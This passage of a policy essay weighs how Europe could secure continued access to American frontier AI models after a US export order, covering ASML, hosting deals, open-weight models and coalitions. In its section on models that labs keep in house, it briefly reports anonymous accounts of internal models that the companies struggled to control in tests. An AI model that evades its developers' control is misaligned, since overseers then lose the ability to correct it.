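Christakis supports his view that the order was a security dispute, rather than an attempt to cut off Europe, by considering what other powers officials could have used to withdraw the models from everyone. The Defense Production Act lets the government direct companies to accept and prioritise orders, but not to recall a product. The emergency-powers statute requires a threat that comes largely from abroad. No agency can recall an AI model the way the Food and Drug Administration can act against a drug. Export control was quick, and it has always treated foreign and domestic access differently. In the 1990s, for example, the United States restricted exports of strong encryption while Americans could use it freely at home.

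This is persuasive about the government's intentions. AI Frontiers also finds it plausible that the administration wanted to block Fable for Americans too, but still concludes that the order revealed the US government's power to cut off access. The two views are compatible, since a government can have the power to cut Europe off without having intended to do so.

An accidental cut-off is a bigger problem for the leverage argument than a hostile one, though, because a threat can deter only people who are thinking about it. Leicht says that officials did not seriously consider the effects on allies, and the lab had no time to remind them. A data centre in Frankfurt could have deterred the cut-off only if it had been so important that the Commerce Department thought of it without being reminded.

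Leicht's proposed contract would not have applied either. It guarantees equal treatment with the American market, and on 12 June nobody had Fable 5, so he says the shutdown was "perfectly compliant" with it. The contract is meant to protect against American firms keeping a model while foreign firms lose it. He thinks security concerns are less likely to cause this, because a model that is safe enough for every American business can hardly be too dangerous for every European one.

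That assumption is weaker for restricted models. When Mythos 5 first came back, Washington let only approved American organisations use it. Leicht accepts that data centres would help less with such models. Foreign bodies would also have to meet shared security standards, including limits on their Chinese connections, and the United States would probably write those standards. ENISA negotiated its access without a hosting deal.

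### ASML and the chip supply chain

Europe's best answer to a threat over chips is ASML, the Dutch company that is the only maker of extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits on advanced chips. American chip designers depend on factories that use these machines. Leicht suggests that a coalition could keep supplying this equipment to the American side and demand a share of the finished chips in return. The coalition could also threaten to limit supplies or, at the extreme, to sell some equipment to China.

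A Substack writer, guywj, argues in *The Future's Not Set* that ASML has yielded almost no leverage in practice. In negotiations over export controls, it has brought the Netherlands more American pressure, because the United States can escalate over security, finance and trade. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* notes that US foreign-direct-product rules also give the American government legal control over some chip-making machines built abroad with American technology. ASML makes light sources for its machines in San Diego.

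An embargo would also work slowly. Chip factories already have their machines and would keep producing, at least until they needed parts and servicing. The embargo would first hurt manufacturers in Taiwan and South Korea, whose governments Europe would want on its side. ASML therefore gives Europe little leverage to restore access to a model that is suddenly withdrawn. It is better suited to deterring a long American ban on chip sales to Europe, because each side would then be threatening the other's supply over years.

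### Models that labs keep to themselves

Hosting in Europe would also not stop a lab from deciding by itself to withhold a model. In August 2026 Anthropic described an unreleased "Model 2" that its staff used heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company had no plans to release it. Anthropic called this standard research practice, since it trains many exploratory versions that it never intends to sell. A few weeks later OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cybersecurity capability. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that the general public would get Astra, but only trusted testers would get its strongest hacking capabilities at first.

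By November, employees at the two companies were discussing whether to keep future frontier models in house. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources, who described internal models far more powerful than anything on sale, which the companies had struggled to control in tests. One option would be to sell outsiders only products made with the models, in fields such as science and mathematics. Some staff wanted to stop training new models entirely.

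These sources are anonymous, and neither company has announced such a policy. Anthropic told Mills that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe". But on 30 November Amodei confirmed part of the sources' account. Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve the classifiers that catch misuse, and had limited its own staff's use of one model, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). Anthropic had also postponed training its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company would use the delay to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment (how well it follows its users' intentions and human values), and might extend it in January.

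These measures apply to customers everywhere, so a promise to treat Europeans the same as Americans would give Europeans no grounds to object to them. Europeans would also still be behind the lab itself, which can use models before it releases them. Mills reports that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been an open problem for more than 150 years. No company in Europe or America could have bought access to that model. US agencies may have better access than companies do, since Anthropic has promised them expanded early access.

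A host could threaten to switch off a data centre until the lab released its best model, but it would be demanding a release the lab considered unsafe. That would be hard to reconcile with the EU's own AI Act, which lets the Commission restrict a dangerous model. A more reasonable demand would be supervised access for European experts. Anthropic already gives some outside evaluators of AI models, including METR, access similar to its employees'. European bodies could ask for the same without hosting anything.

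US labs may become legally required to withhold models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects halting AI development completely but proposes American legislation to slow it. CyberScoop reports that he suggested a federal centre decide when a pause in training is warranted. Such a law would give the US government the direct power over domestic models that Christakis found it lacked in June. Officials would then have less reason to misuse export controls, so Europeans would be less likely to lose access to a model that Americans kept, but they would have no vote on the pauses.

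### What the alternatives cost and protect

| Option | Cost to Europe | Time needed | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosting an American lab | A site, power and permits; the lab's rent can cover most of the rest | About two years where power is available | Good against a lab that favours other customers; weak against a US order |
| Access agreement | Negotiation, and perhaps a site or subsidy | Months | Depends on its terms and on who signs |
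| Several suppliers | Some duplicated engineering | Weeks | Good if the US restricts one lab; poor if it restricts them all |
| Open-weight models on European machines | Very roughly $500 million a year for 30 megawatts | Weeks, if the chips are in place | Nobody can withdraw the copy, but it ages |
| A European or allied frontier lab | About $500 billion over four years | At least four years | Strong once it exists; needs American chips until then |
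| Joint bargaining by middle powers | Little money, much political effort | Probably years | Depends on whether the members stay together |

The figure for open-weight models is based on the rent for new American sites, about $16 million per megawatt a year. Older chips in an existing European building could cost much less.

Using several suppliers would have been enough to maintain access for most businesses in June. AI Frontiers points out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was comparable to Fable and free of export controls. But later that month the White House asked OpenAI to hold back its next model too, so the risks of losing access to two American suppliers are not fully independent.

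### Access agreements

Leicht has long argued that middle powers should buy American frontier AI instead of trying to build their own, most directly in *Import Imperatives*. But it is hard to write a contract that survives a government order. Ballesteros and Lundblad propose terms that guarantee continued access, let customers move their work elsewhere, impose real penalties for withdrawal and provide fallback access to essential assets.

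A lab would probably accept penalties for its own commercial decisions, but it would insist on an exception for orders it must legally obey, and that exception would have covered 12 June. The fallback is more promising because it could work without the lab breaking the law. For instance, a trustee in Europe could hold a copy of an older model and release it to an operator if the service stopped. The weights would have to be in Europe beforehand, since sending them after an order would be an export. The US government might also require the lab to keep a remote shut-off.

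Only the US government can promise to give notice before it issues an order. Chatham House recommends bilateral agreements that set out access guarantees and the conditions for suspending them. Leicht is wary of these because Washington can reopen them over an unrelated complaint, as it did with Britain. He is probably right that a lab is a steadier partner than Washington on price and release dates. But a contract with a lab cannot bind the Commerce Department, so a country that fears another June letter needs agreements with both the lab and Washington, even though a president may break the second.

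### European developers and open-weight models

Mistral, the leading French developer, is a European-owned alternative available today, but its models trail the American ones. Birchall cites a survey by the cloud company CUDO Compute in which 43% of British organisations put cost and performance ahead of sovereignty when choosing where to run AI. Governments sometimes decide differently. France's domestic intelligence agency announced in June that it would replace the American data-analysis company Palantir with a French supplier, ChapsVision, and the German Marshall Fund reports a similar change in Germany. For routine work, a somewhat weaker model may be acceptable if it comes from a supplier that Washington cannot order to stop service.

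GlobalCapital's *Europe must bolster capital markets in response to US AI interventions* calls it "fanciful" to expect European firms to catch up any time soon. In *The Moonshot*, Leicht estimates that a competitive lab would need about 3 million Nvidia Blackwell-class chips and 5 to 6 gigawatts of power, at a cost of $275–300 billion for the computing alone. Buying roughly half of the existing AI developer sector outside the US and China would account for only about $25 billion of the total. He admits that his numbers could be well off, but even half his total would be many times what the EU hopes to raise for its gigafactories.

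Open-weight models are a much cheaper way to get AI access that nobody can cut off. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that on 3 December the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models, and the best American open-weight model was about six months behind. A European operator that downloaded Kimi could keep running it during any dispute with Washington or Beijing, for as long as its chips lasted.

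A three-month delay matters little to a tax office but a lot to a team defending a power grid against attackers with newer tools. The German Marshall Fund judges that Chinese models can do most of what Fable 5 does but are unlikely to match Mythos 5 soon. Raschka's comparison also leaves out the models that labs keep in house, so the gap to the true frontier is larger. Some open developers keep up partly by learning from the leaders' released models, and Leicht doubts that this can continue if the leaders stop releasing them.

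China could also stop publishing its best models. Its proposed export controls exempt models that are already public, but not future ones. A ministry would also have to check a Chinese model for hidden flaws, which nobody can yet do reliably.

Open-weight models make hosting less risky. If a lab left or had to stop its service, the building and power supply would remain, and a European owner of the chips could run an open-weight model on them instead. Chatham House thinks domestic data centres partly increase sovereignty even when foreign firms build them. The increase is larger if the contract leaves the chips under European ownership.

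### Joint action by middle powers

Leicht's $500 billion lab would need a coalition, because no single middle power could pay for it or withstand American pressure alone. He would start with the EU, Canada and Australia, and doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join. Washington could tempt members away one at a time, for example by offering Britain large data centres and a broad exemption from export controls. He therefore wants members to irrevocably commit most of their money and infrastructure at the start.

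He does not yet favour building it. In the July interview he still preferred that the United States make the models and its allies supply equipment, manufacturing and data centres.

Guywj proposes a cheaper trial, in which the same countries would first pool what they already control and use it to bargain for access to American models. His list, taken from an article by Judith Dada in the Economist, includes Dutch lithography, South Korean memory chips, Japanese chip-making equipment, Canadian and Norwegian energy, German industrial data and British security expertise. Washington could split this coalition just as it could the other one, but the members would find out before spending $500 billion. If they held together, they could use the same organisation to build a lab later.

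Forethought's *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced* recommends that middle powers insist on the same commercial terms as American companies. If Washington refuses, the essay proposes that they stop sending chips to the United States and turn to China. Washington would have good reason to doubt this threat from European governments that depend on American weapons and intelligence. Carrying it out would also leave them relying on Beijing, which has discussed limiting foreigners' access to China's best models.

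Smaller forms of cooperation would be easier to start. AI Frontiers suggests common purchasing standards, shared monitoring of AI incidents and, more ambitiously, joint procurement like that for the Eurofighter jet. Governments that bought access together could ask for one set of continuity terms, and a lab would find it harder to refuse the group than to refuse Austria alone.
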